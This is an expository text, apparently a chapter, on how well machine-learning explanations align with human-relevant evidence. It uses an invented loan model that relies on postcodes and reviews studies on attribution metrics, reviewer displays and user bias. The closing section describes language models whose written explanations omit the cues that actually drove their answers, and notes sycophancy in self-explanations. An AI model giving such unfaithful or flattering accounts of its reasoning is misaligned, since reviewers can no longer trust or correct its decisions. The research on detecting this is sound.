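An attribution gives every feature a score, so the designer must decide how high a score must be for a feature to be included in *S*. For many of their photographs, Boggust and colleagues used the five patches with the highest LIME scores. For some text, they added words one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, until the model made the same prediction with 85% confidence from those words alone.

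Combining the scores with whether the model was right gives eight patterns:

| Features the model used | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same as the person's | human aligned | confuser |
| Only some of the person's | sufficient subset | insufficient subset |
| The person's and others | context dependent | context confusion |
| Almost none of the person's | sufficient context | distractor |

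Accuracy figures cannot reveal the "context dependent" and "sufficient context" cases, because the model's answers there are correct. For example, one image network correctly labelled a snowmobile because of a helmet, and might well fail when no helmet is present. A bank could use the table only for loans it had granted, since nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Boggust and colleagues tried the method with a dermatologist, who spent 30 minutes examining a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. The dermatologist began to trust the model after seeing cancers that it had recognized from the lesion itself. But in the low-overlap images, the model relied on the surrounding skin and on artifacts that appeared only in pictures of benign lesions. The dermatologist could tolerate a few such cases, but saw so many that they said, "I would discard the model."

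A machine-learning researcher used the scores to examine beer reviews that they had previously skimmed in a big unsorted file. In 45 minutes, they found that a model was judging a beer's appearance from general praise such as "beautiful". The word was inside the passage that people had marked, so the overlap looked good even though the model was using a shortcut. The researcher also noticed for the first time that some low-overlap reviews had incomplete or incorrect human markings. Each study involved one person and no comparison with another way of searching, so the studies show what a person can find with the scores but not how reliably.

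### Scoring a whole model

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, average the overlap over many decisions to get one number for a model:

EA = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ

Here *N* is the number of cases and *A*ᵢ is the overlap score for case *i*. The score is either intersection over union or the Pointing Game, which gives 1 if the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the region people marked and 0 otherwise.

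To test whether this reveals a shortcut, they added a small coloured square to the corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained one model on images in which each digit had its own colour, such as red for every 0, and another on images with random colours.

| | Trained on random colours | Trained on matching colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when colours match | 98.1% | 99.6% |
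| Accuracy when colours are random | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Top pixel is in the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Top pixel is in the square | 0.0% | 93.7% |

A developer who tested only on images with matching colours would choose the model with the shortcut. The score for the digit reveals the problem even if nobody suspects the square, as long as someone has specified that the digit is the evidence the model should use.

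That condition matters more when there are several kinds of proper evidence. Bang and colleagues trained models to recognize smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained one on images in which black hair nearly always went with smiling. It was 93.6% accurate on test images with a similar bias but 66.2% on balanced ones. Its top pixel was never in the mouth, while the top pixel for a model trained on balanced images was there 26.3% of the time.

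They then trained three more models on balanced images, all 92% or 93% accurate. The top pixel was in the mouth for 84.0% of images with one model, 39.0% with another and only 0.2% with the third, which relied mostly on the nose. Checking only the mouth would therefore have given the third model about as low a score as the model that had learned from hair colour. Comparing the explanations with several regions distinguished the two models, because the third model's top pixel was almost never in the hair.

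The score also depends on the explanation method. Simple gradients, which measure how much the output responds to small changes in each pixel, gave average intersection over union scores of 0 to 0.2 across 195 image classifiers. GradCAM gave averages of 0.1 to 0.6 for the same classifiers. A bank can therefore compare two models' scores only if it uses the same method for both, and a fixed pass mark such as 0.5 means little.

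### The same overlap in very different cases

In the loan case, the model's four largest attributions are for postcode, savings, debt and missed payments. The reviewer's four relevant features are debt, missed payments, job tenure and savings. The sets share three of five features, so intersection over union is 0.6 and the other two scores are 0.75. The model and reviewer look broadly in agreement by these scores, even though the postcode decided the outcome, because the scores count features without weighting them by how much each one contributed.

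Three more invented applicants show how much this matters. Applicant A is the original one, and the baseline is −0.80 for all four.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | +0.40 | +0.90 | +1.20 | +0.60 |
| Missed payments | +0.30 | +0.70 | +0.90 | +0.40 |
| Short job tenure | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Savings | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Postcode | +1.10 | +0.10 | +1.10 | +0.10 |
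| Final score (above zero means rejection) | +0.70 | +0.65 | +2.50 | +0.05 |
| Intersection over union, top four features | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Postcode's share of absolute attribution | 44% | 5% | 31% | 6% |
| Score without the postcode | −0.40 | +0.55 | +1.40 | −0.05 |

A bank could flag applications by any of three rules:

- **Low overlap:** intersection over union is below a threshold.
- **High share:** model-only features account for more than a set share of the absolute attribution.
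- **Changed decision:** the decision changes when the software removes the model-only features.

The overlap rule can't distinguish A from B, where the postcode hardly mattered. When both sets have four features, intersection over union can only be 0, 0.14, 0.33, 0.6 or 1. A threshold of 0.5 doesn't flag A, while a threshold of 0.7 flags A, B and C. No threshold flags D, a borderline applicant whose postcode led to rejection, because the postcode isn't among the top four features.

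The share rule is more flexible. A threshold of 40% flags only A, and one of 25% also flags C. Catching D would require a threshold of about 5%, but the bank would then flag many applications in which an odd feature had a trivial effect.

The changed-decision rule flags A and D but misses C, who would have been rejected anyway. Missing C may be fine for judging the applicant, but not for checking the model's reasoning. A looser rule could also flag applications whose score comes close to zero without the postcode, but a margin wide enough to catch C at +1.40 would also catch B at +0.55. In this example, it works better to flag an application if either the share exceeds 25% or the decision changes, which catches A, C and D but not B.

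Both rules need to treat related features as a group. In the earlier variant of the loan case, where location is spread over eleven columns, intersection over union is a perfect 1. Each column has only 4% of the attribution, and removing any one leaves a score of +0.60, which is still a rejection. The columns trigger the rules only when they are treated as a group. But effects within a group can cancel out, so the software should also try removing features one at a time.

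### What it means to remove a feature

The changed-decision rule runs the model again, so it doesn't depend on the attribution being right. Researchers have used similar tests to evaluate explanations. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) cites Serrano and Smith, who measured how often a decision flipped after they zeroed the weight a network gave to part of its input.

The altered input may be unlike anything the model has seen, which *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) calls the main drawback of common tests of faithfulness. For example, Wang and Wang (2022) report in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that masking pixels at random reduced an image network's performance faster than masking the pixels GradCAM ranked highest. Judged by this result alone, random scores would be the better explanation.

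*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats a removal test as valid only if developers trained the model on inputs altered in the same way. A bank whose model was not trained on blank postcodes should therefore replace the postcode with other real ones. It should also change rents and distance to the nearest branch to match, because a city postcode with rural rents would also be unlike the training data.

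Different replacements may give different answers, so another threshold is needed. The software could try 100 postcodes from past applications and flag the case if more than, say, 30 of them lead to approval. A lower threshold would catch more cases in which location mattered, but it would also flag more borderline applicants whose result would change with almost any change to their application.

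### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a bank rejects 1,000 applications a month, 50 of them because of model-only features. A loose threshold that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the rest gives reviewers 45 real cases and 190 false alarms. A strict one that catches 60% and wrongly flags 5% gives them 30 real cases and about 48 false alarms. The loose threshold finds 15 more cases but also produces about 140 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a missed case does. The bank also has to check a sample of unflagged applications to estimate how many cases it missed.

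*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) suggests two ways to set such a threshold. One is to flag as many cases as reviewers have time for. The other is to flag the same share of cases as had poor explanations in a sample labelled by people. The paper's system, REX, uses people's ratings and measures of faithfulness and stability to learn to predict which explanations are poor. When it expects an explanation to be poor, it withholds both the model's prediction and the explanation and leaves the case to a person.

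They also tested whether the model's confidence could show which cases to flag, since many systems already send uncertain cases to people. Participants rated explanations of 1,050 predictions about whether a football shot would score, with five people rating each. The researchers measured how often each method ranked a good explanation above a poor one, where guessing would give 0.5. Confidence scored 0.46 and REX scored 0.64, which is better but far from reliable. A model can be very confident because of a shortcut, so a bank that reviews only uncertain decisions could miss the postcode cases.

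Withholding cases can also bring back the problem with the relevance filter. If REX has learned that officers dislike explanations that mention postcodes, it will pass applications with such explanations to someone who decides them without seeing the model's reasons. Nearly all the explanations that officers do see will then look sensible. A flag avoids this, however it is displayed, if the officer can see what caused it.

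### Unexpected evidence can be valid

A mismatch with human attention does not prove that the model made a mistake. In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) asked a visual question-answering model what type of tennis court a picture showed. People looked mainly at the player, while the explanation marked the orange clay and the lines, which are better evidence. When the question was whether people in a boat were rowing forward or backward, human attention was on the boat, while the explanation marked the oars and the splash. The model answered both questions correctly despite the poor overlap. Shen picked these examples to illustrate the point, so they don't show how common such cases are.

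The dermatologist made a similar observation about images in which the model had used both the lesion and the skin around it. Cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible border, so the model might have detected changes that people miss. But in the same set of images, the model also relied on artifacts that would be useless in a clinic. The overlap score can't show whether the model has found a real sign of cancer or is relying on an artifact.

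One way to tell them apart is to test the model where the suspected shortcut no longer works, as Bang and colleagues did by randomizing the colours. A bank could check whether the postcode still predicts repayment among applicants with similar incomes and debts, or in a region that the training data did not cover. Even if it does, the bank may have reasons not to use it, for example because it stands in for race. A flag should therefore prompt an investigation, not automatically reverse the decision.

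Some cases will be flagged only because the list of relevant features is incomplete. Boggust and colleagues point out that a person may need to see a hockey player or an ice rink to know that a round black object is a puck, yet a standard annotation marks only the puck. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) recommends allowing for several valid human explanations when a task is ambiguous. A bank could do this by adding features to the list after investigating and accepting them. But if officers can add any feature they have grown used to seeing, the list will gradually come to match the model and the flags will stop.

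### Scoring explanation methods by agreement with people

Researchers also use overlap to compare explanation methods, applying several to one model and favouring the one whose highlights best match what people marked. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls plausibility the most fundamental property of a valid explanation, and *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people need it to make sense of an explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, keeps plausibility as a goal partly because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret.

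Wang and Wang object that if a model works in a strange way, a faithful explanation of it should look strange too. They demonstrated this with a simple digit classifier whose true attributions they could read directly. At first, the pixel with the largest attribution was on the digit in every image, which gave a Pointing Game score of 100%. They then changed the weights for the top left pixel so that it always had the largest attribution. The score fell to 0%, although the attributions were still exact and the model's accuracy stayed at 79.51%.

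The change raised the scores of all ten digits by the same amount, so it could not affect any answer. The example proves that an exact explanation can get the worst possible agreement score, but the pixel was not a shortcut. It also shows a weakness in the high-share rule, which would have flagged every image because of a feature that never changed a decision.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, treat agreement with human expectations as a measure of how understandable an explanation is, not of whether it is correct. People can also come to understand a surprising explanation by changing their expectations, for instance by learning that punctuation affects the model's predictions.

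Their experiments suggest that readers' expectations often need changing. In one film review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48, so a reader might expect more positive words, such as "flawless", to score at least as high. They did so only 3.1% of the time. Readers might also expect words such as "the" and "of" to have almost no effect, but more than a third of their scores fell outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05. An explanation method that always gave these words a score of zero would match expectations better but describe the model less accurately.

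Choosing an explanation method by its agreement with reviewers can therefore have the same effect as a relevance filter. Suppose a bank compares a method that reports the postcode with one that misses it. Both may agree equally well with the officers on applications where the model uses only debt, savings and other familiar features. But the method that misses the postcode scores higher on applications where the postcode mattered, and its lead grows the more often the model relies on the postcode. Choosing that method hides the postcode although nobody decided to hide it, and the bank may even describe the choice as the result of a benchmark.

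This objection doesn't apply to how Bang and colleagues use overlap. They compare models using the same explanation method, so a low score can reveal something about a model. When researchers compare methods on the same model, a low score may mean that a method is inaccurate or that it has accurately shown something odd about the model. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes the same ambiguity, which agreement alone cannot resolve.

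Shen's work shows how this affects conclusions about models. An earlier study found a correlation of −0.20 between explanations and human attention and concluded that such models focus on different things from people. Using GLIMPSE, Shen found a correlation of +0.25 and argues that the earlier method was at fault, while acknowledging that the two studies used different models and perhaps different images. Higher agreement alone would be weak support for that argument, but Shen also removed the image regions that each method ranked highest. The model's confidence fell faster with GLIMPSE than with the five alternatives tested, although these did not include the earlier study's method.

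Measures of faithfulness do not settle the choice either, because several of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). A bank can avoid some of this disagreement by training a test model with a known shortcut, like the coloured squares, and checking which explanation methods find it. A method that marks the digit when the model used the square would score well on agreement with people but fail this test.

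## Displaying disagreement while keeping the explanation readable

A flag can show a loan officer that the model relied on a feature outside the bank's list of relevant ones, such as the applicant's postcode. She then needs to see which feature it was, how much it counted and whether it changed the decision. If the screen lists every column in the application, she may stop reading before she reaches the postcode.

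### Five ways to show an unexpected feature

| Display | What the officer can see in the loan case | What it costs her | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide model-only features | Debt, missed payments, job tenure and savings | Very little reading, but she gets no sign of the postcode | Law students trusted a biased model when its explanation left out race and gender |
| Grey them out | All five features, but not the size or direction of the postcode's effect | Little extra reading | A panel's filter improved decisions on one set of film reviews but not on another |
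| Keep the full attribution and mark the relevant features | Everything | A lot of reading if the model has many features | Lai and colleagues proposed it but did not test it |
| Use separate colours for human and model reasons | Where she and the model agree | She has to learn a second colour code | Only indirect, from research on how people read coloured text |
| Put the strongest model-only feature first | The postcode, before anything else | It may distract her from the other features | Employment counsellors did worse when a listed feature contradicted their beliefs |

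Greying out the postcode keeps it in view but removes the colour that showed the size and direction of its effect. A grey "postcode" looks the same whether it added 1.10 to the score or 0.01. A designer could instead keep the bar at full length and grey only its label.

Attribution displays usually use colour for direction, such as red for rejection and blue for approval. If colour also has to show whether officers consider a feature relevant, the display needs four colours and a legend. A plain heading such as "Outside the bank's list" can show which features officers don't consider relevant without adding colours.

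Showing the full attribution leaves nothing out and works well for a model with five features. With forty features, the officer has to search for the one that mattered, and the designer again has to choose a few to emphasize.

### How people misread highlighted words

All five designs assume that people understand a display as its designer intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They asked 50 online workers to read 150 sentences from reviews, with each word on a background between white and deep red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to a sentiment classifier, on a scale from 1 to 7.

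There was no such model, and the colours were random. Long words, short words and emotional words therefore had the same colours on average, so anything other than colour that affected the ratings was a distortion. To find these distortions, the researchers fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + f₄(sentiment) + … + adjustments for the person and the sentence

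Each *f* is a curve estimated from the ratings. If word length made no difference, its curve would be flat.

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people did read the display, but several other factors also affected them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. They were higher in short sentences and drifted upwards over the session. People also judged each colour against the others in the sentence, so the same shade could seem strong in one sentence and weak in another.

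The sentiment curve is the most relevant to confirmation bias. Participants rated strongly positive or negative words as more important to the model than their colours justified. They seem to have judged importance partly by what would have mattered to them. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. A loan officer could discount a postcode's bar in the same way, in effect applying her own relevance filter to the explanation.

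The effect of sentiment is less certain than the others. It did not reappear in a later study in which 60 people rated real attributions from integrated gradients. A study of 25 German speakers used a fact-checking task and did not measure sentiment, though some participants also mixed their own opinions with what the colours showed. But word length distorted the ratings in all three studies.

Some participants treated a very pale colour as no colour. One gave a faintly coloured surname the lowest rating and commented that the model probably hadn't noticed it. In the version of the loan case with eleven location columns, each column would have a faint tint, so an officer might conclude that the model had not used location.

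In the study with real attributions, Schuff and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was a bar chart, separate from the text, in which every word had a bar of the same width on a fixed scale. For the other, they adjusted the colours, using the curves from the first study to predict how important each word would seem. They deepened the colours of words people were likely to underrate and lightened those of words people were likely to overrate.

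The bar chart eliminated the effect of word length, and the adjusted colours eliminated the drift over the session. Neither removed most of the other distortions. People still compared each word with its neighbours when they saw fixed-scale bars, which the researchers had expected to prevent this. The adjusted colours also introduced a distortion related to word length.

Bars are the better choice for a loan display because labels such as "debt" and "missed payments" differ in length, and a bar leaves the original score unchanged. The researchers suggest that correcting for people's beliefs would require adjustments for each person. A bank that did this would have to exaggerate the postcode's bar for officers who tend to dismiss postcodes, and the display would no longer show what the model did. Stating the postcode's effect in words would be more honest.

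### When the bad reason is in plain view

Even if the officer reads the bar correctly, she may not see anything wrong with it. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied this with a loan model biased against women. They created the bias by taking real loans from the lending website Prosper, inventing a gender for each borrower so that men had repaid on time more often, and training the model on this data.

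The 350 participants judged whether each of ten applicants would repay on time. Some saw the applicant's gender in the profile, and others saw a university instead. The model marked down applicants from women's colleges, so the university was a proxy for gender. A proxy is a feature that carries information about another one, as a postcode can for race. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The university's bar was as visible as the gender bar.

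In each set of ten, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. The researchers measured the fairness of decisions by

parity = share of women approved / share of men approved

The model's own parity was thus 0.67, where 1 means equal treatment. American anti-discrimination guidelines treat anything below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

After the first ten applicants, everyone learned that the model had failed this test. Some of those who saw universities also received a chart showing how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The rest received a general warning that models can discriminate through substitutes, such as zip code for race. All participants then judged ten more applicants.

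| Comparison | Change in rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | Change in parity |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations, gender in the profile | −0.89* | −0.13* |
| Adding explanations, university in the profile | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias to people with explanations, gender | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Disclosing the bias to people with explanations, university | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias and the link between college and gender, with explanations | −0.66* | +0.16* |
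| The same two disclosures without explanations | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Explanations and both disclosures compared with neither, university | −0.46* | +0.03 |

Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

People who saw gender in the bar chart noticed that the model was unfair, while those who saw the university did not. Yet explanations made decisions less fair in both groups. With gender in the profile, the approval rate for women was 13 percentage points lower among participants who saw explanations than among those who did not. With the university, it was 7 points lower. The approval rate for men did not change significantly in either group.

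This is strong evidence against the assumption that showing reviewers a bad reason is enough. Reviewers also have to recognize that the reason is bad and then act on it. The participants with the university chart mostly did not recognize it, while those with the gender chart did but still moved closer to the model. Most of the law students in the bail experiment acted on what they saw, but rejecting a whole model may be easier than overruling it on one applicant.

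The written comments suggest how explanations led people to agree. Without explanations, participants judged a college by what they already knew, and one participant had never heard of it. With explanations, they were more likely to adopt the model's view, for example by saying that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations can help people rationalize an unfair prediction. An officer who saw a large bar beside a postcode might likewise decide that the area must be risky.

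Participants who generally trusted AI were more likely to rate the model as fair, but only when the bias operated through the university. General trust may matter more when evidence of bias is hard to interpret.

Disclosure helped people interpret the university's bar. After learning about the bias and the women's colleges, participants with explanations raised their approval of women by 10 points. Their accuracy fell by one or two points, partly because following the model's bias made decisions more accurate on the invented data. Without explanations, the same disclosures changed opinions of the model but did not significantly change decisions. Goyal and colleagues think these participants lacked the information to overturn individual predictions.

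The disclosures may not account for all of the improvement. Between the two sets of applicants, a survey asked participants about fairness for the first time, and every participant then received some disclosure. No group simply judged another ten applicants, so the survey question itself may have changed some decisions.

The table's last row shows that participants who had both explanations and disclosures made decisions about as fair as those of participants who had neither. The disclosures seem to have undone harm that the explanations caused. This is a good reason to add disclosures if a bank has to show explanations, but it does not show that the combination is better than the prediction alone.

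Some participants couldn't remember which colleges admitted only women when they needed to know. Another suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but couldn't tell from the chart whether the model was discriminating. Officers could also forget a warning given in a training session, so the link between a postcode and race belongs next to the postcode's bar. Even then, some officers will defer to the model. One participant wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

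### Showing each feature's share of the bias

In the Prosper experiment, participants received information about bias after one set of cases and before another. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed it alongside each decision. They asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to candidates whose records came from real criminal cases. Each participant did this alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in varying order.

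The chart had a dashed line for the model's overall bias and a bar for how much each feature contributed to it. To calculate such a bar, a designer would first measure the gap *S* between two groups in how often the model's positive predictions are right. The designer would then shuffle one feature among the cases and measure the gap again:

contribution of feature j to the bias = S − average of S after shuffling j

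Suppose the repayment rate among borrowers the loan model approved differs by 12 percentage points between two ethnic groups. If the gap falls to 3 points when the bank shuffles postcodes among applicants, postcode contributes 9 points. This figure describes the whole model, so the bar showing it would be just as long for an applicant whose postcode made no difference. An officer would still need the ordinary attribution for the case she is reviewing.

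The researchers generated the numbers in the parole charts at random, so the charts did not describe a real model. They also balanced the recommendations so that half were wrong. The experiment could therefore test how people respond to a bias chart, but not whether the chart's information helps them correct a biased model.

The researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between groups of candidates, ignoring which group came out ahead:

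| | Working alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. But the number of decisions doubled each time, and chance alone produces smaller gaps when there are more decisions. If someone treats both groups alike and is right 60% of the time, the expected gap is approximately

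0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n)

where *n* is the number of decisions about each group. With 4, 8 and 16 decisions per group, this gives about 28, 20 and 14 points. The gaps in the experiment follow nearly the same path, so they could have arisen even if nobody was biased and the charts did nothing. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter significantly, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

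The share of parole denials that were correct also rose, from 45.3% when participants decided alone to 53.5% with AI and 62.8% with the chart, which may have a similar cause. Half the candidates had reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all denials across participants must have been correct. The 45.3% average is lower than that, which suggests that participants who denied parole to few candidates, or to none, pulled it down. This is most likely when each person makes only eight decisions.

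Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, and agreement with the AI went from 58.9% without the chart to 56.6% with it, which could easily be chance. The clearest effect was a drop in usability, from 72.8 with the recommendation alone to 65.2 with the chart, on a standard questionnaire scored out of 100. Even after watching an introductory video, participants correctly identified the amount of bias only 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. A bank that wants officers to know about bias would probably do better to tell them in one sentence than to add a second chart.

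### Making reviewers think before they agree

If people use explanations as reasons to agree, a designer can also change when the explanations appear. Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgement at the moment of decision so that the person has to think. The idea comes partly from medicine, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis does this.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates, so that ingredient was missing from the on-screen list, although participants could see it in the photograph.

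Two ordinary displays showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. Three forcing designs delayed them:

- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** they recorded their own answer first and could then change it.
- **Wait:** they waited 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

| Cases in which the AI was wrong | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
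|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Over-reliance fell from 64% to 48%, a small-to-medium effect (*d* = 0.36). But even with forcing, people caught far fewer of these errors than those who worked without the AI. Being shown a wrong answer hurt their performance, and a delay only partly offset this.

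Across all cases, participants found the right ingredient 56% of the time with the ordinary displays, 57% with forcing, and 42% without the AI. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, the nearly equal totals with and without forcing imply that it hurt a little when the AI was right. Given that a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages work out to roughly 72% correct with ordinary displays and 67% with forcing when the AI was right. Forcing would then do more harm than good overall if the AI were wrong in fewer than about one case in five. This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, but it is a reason to save forcing for flagged cases.

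Limiting the wait to flagged applications would also save time. A 30-second wait on 1,000 applications a month adds more than eight hours of work. If a bank flagged 235 of them, as with the looser threshold in the earlier example, the wait would add about two hours. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their study provides no evidence that recording one's own answer works better than clicking a button, which takes almost no time.

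Participants rated forcing as more complex than the ordinary displays (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less willing to use the system frequently (3.62 against 3.78), but this difference was not significant. Across all designs, people who trusted the AI more and liked the system better tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups got significantly better at finding the carbohydrate source.

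In the loan case, an officer who records only her decision before seeing the model's can miss a disagreement about the reasons. If she would reject the applicant because of debt, she writes "reject", sees that the model's decision is the same, and feels confirmed. The model's use of the postcode never comes up. She would need to record her main reasons as well, and the screen would need to show them beside the model's. The bank would then also have a record of what she believed before the model could influence her.

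Research on related interventions does not support a confident prediction about any new display. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted correct AI advice and rejected incorrect advice. The intervention helped in seven, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty experiments used novices. Twenty also used a multi-step procedure, which in this field typically means that people answer before they see the AI's advice. The results may therefore overstate how well a display would work if banks showed it from the start.

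### A proposed display for the loan case

The following design is an untested proposal based on these results. It uses the same invented application as before, in which the model rejects any score above zero.

| Part of the screen | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Reject. Score +0.70 |
| Starting point | Average applicant: −0.80 |
| Main reasons on the bank's list | Debt +0.40, missed payments +0.30, savings −0.50 |
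| Outside the bank's list | **Postcode +1.10. Without it, the score would be −0.40 and the model would approve.** |
| Not shown | One feature, +0.20 in total, which is 8% of the absolute attribution |

The familiar reasons come first and are kept short, with bars of equal thickness on a fixed scale beside the numbers. They include the savings, because listing only reasons for rejection would leave out the evidence in the applicant's favour. The postcode has its own place so that the officer sees it, but no alarming colour, so that she has enough attention left for the rest of the file. It is not yet known whether the postcode works better below the familiar reasons or above them.

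The sentence about approval makes this a contrastive explanation, meaning it explains why the model gave this answer instead of another. The officer is likely to think that debt and missed payments were enough to reject the applicant, and the sentence corrects that belief. It also gives her a basis for overturning an individual prediction, which Goyal and colleagues thought their participants lacked. If the model's features interact, the sentence should instead report how many other realistic postcodes led to approval.

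If the bank knows that postcodes in its data are associated with race, it should say so on the same line, because officers may forget a warning they received in training. If the model uses several location columns, the line should show their combined effect.

The space for features outside the list should appear in every file, even when no feature qualifies. For applicant B in the earlier comparison, whose postcode contributed only +0.10, it would read "none above the threshold", and the postcode and job tenure would make up the 7% not shown. The officer can be reassured by this entry only if they know that the software would have listed a feature there for an applicant like A.

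For flagged cases, the officer could record her decision and main reasons before seeing the model's. A stronger version would first show her a partial explanation, with the starting point and the familiar reasons but not the recommendation or the postcode. She would then judge whether those reasons are enough for the model to reject. They leave the score at −0.60, or −0.40 with job tenure, so if she adds them up, she will find that something is missing before she learns what it is. This takes time and arithmetic, which some officers will resent.

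Finally, the officer needs a way to act on what she notices. Participants in the Prosper experiment often recognized the bias but then agreed with the model or chose a neutral answer. On a flagged file, the bank could replace the general "accept" button with a question about whether the postcode is an acceptable basis for the decision, and send the file to a second person if she answers no or doesn't know. Officers may learn to click "yes" automatically, so the bank should occasionally include files where it already knows the answer is no.

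## Explanations that language models write for their reviewers

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the whole application and writes a recommendation in prose. It recommends rejection because the applicant's debt is high for her income and she has missed two payments. It would have recommended approval if the same application had a different postcode. The loan officer again sees two familiar reasons, although this time no designer has removed the postcode. In an attribution display, the postcode has a score before the designer removes it, so an auditor can compare the display with the full list of scores. A written explanation has no such list, and no total that would reveal a missing reason.

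Researchers call an account like this a self-explanation. As Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, natural-language explanations aren't limited to the words of the input, so a model can cite a lending principle that appears nowhere in the file. The bank could try to calculate attributions for the language model and compare them with its explanation, but *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that the amount of computation required makes attributions hard to calculate for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

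Self-explanations may favour familiar reasons. Developers often train language models on people's preferences between answers, and models tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that sycophancy helps make self-explanations convincing and that people may more readily accept explanations that match their beliefs. If so, training could have the same effect as a relevance filter without anyone intending it. The paper argues for this but does not measure it.

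### Text written before the answer and text written after it

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is part of how the model reaches its answer, so changing the text can change the answer. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Users may see neither kind of text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what seems to be a summary of the reasoning text.

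Reasoning text may look like better evidence because the model used it. But Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that text can be useful in a calculation without describing it. They compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. She would write down whatever helped her continue, perhaps in private shorthand, and much of her thinking would never reach the board. In symbols,

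S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where *S*_k is all the text after *k* steps, starting with the user's question, *M* is the model, and ⊕ means adding the model's next piece of text to the end.

They illustrate the problem with the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first comes from multiplying earlier ones in pairs and adding the products, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program needs the first five numbers to calculate the sixth, but a reader who sees only the list can't tell what rule the program used. The program could even add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back, in which case the calculation would still work but the list would mislead anyone who took it literally.

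In the loan case, the application stays in the model's input at every step, so the model can use the postcode without ever mentioning it. The whiteboard comparison shows only that this is possible, and Levy and colleagues rely on earlier experiments for the claim that it happens.

### Cues that affect the answer but not the explanation

Researchers can test a model's explanations by adding a cue that pushes it towards a particular answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions the cue. For example, a bank could add the line "a colleague thinks this one should be rejected" to an application. If the line changed the recommendation from approval to rejection, a faithful explanation would mention it. An early test of this kind, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023), found that explanations do not always mention what influenced the answer.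 Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) later found the same in models that write reasoning text.

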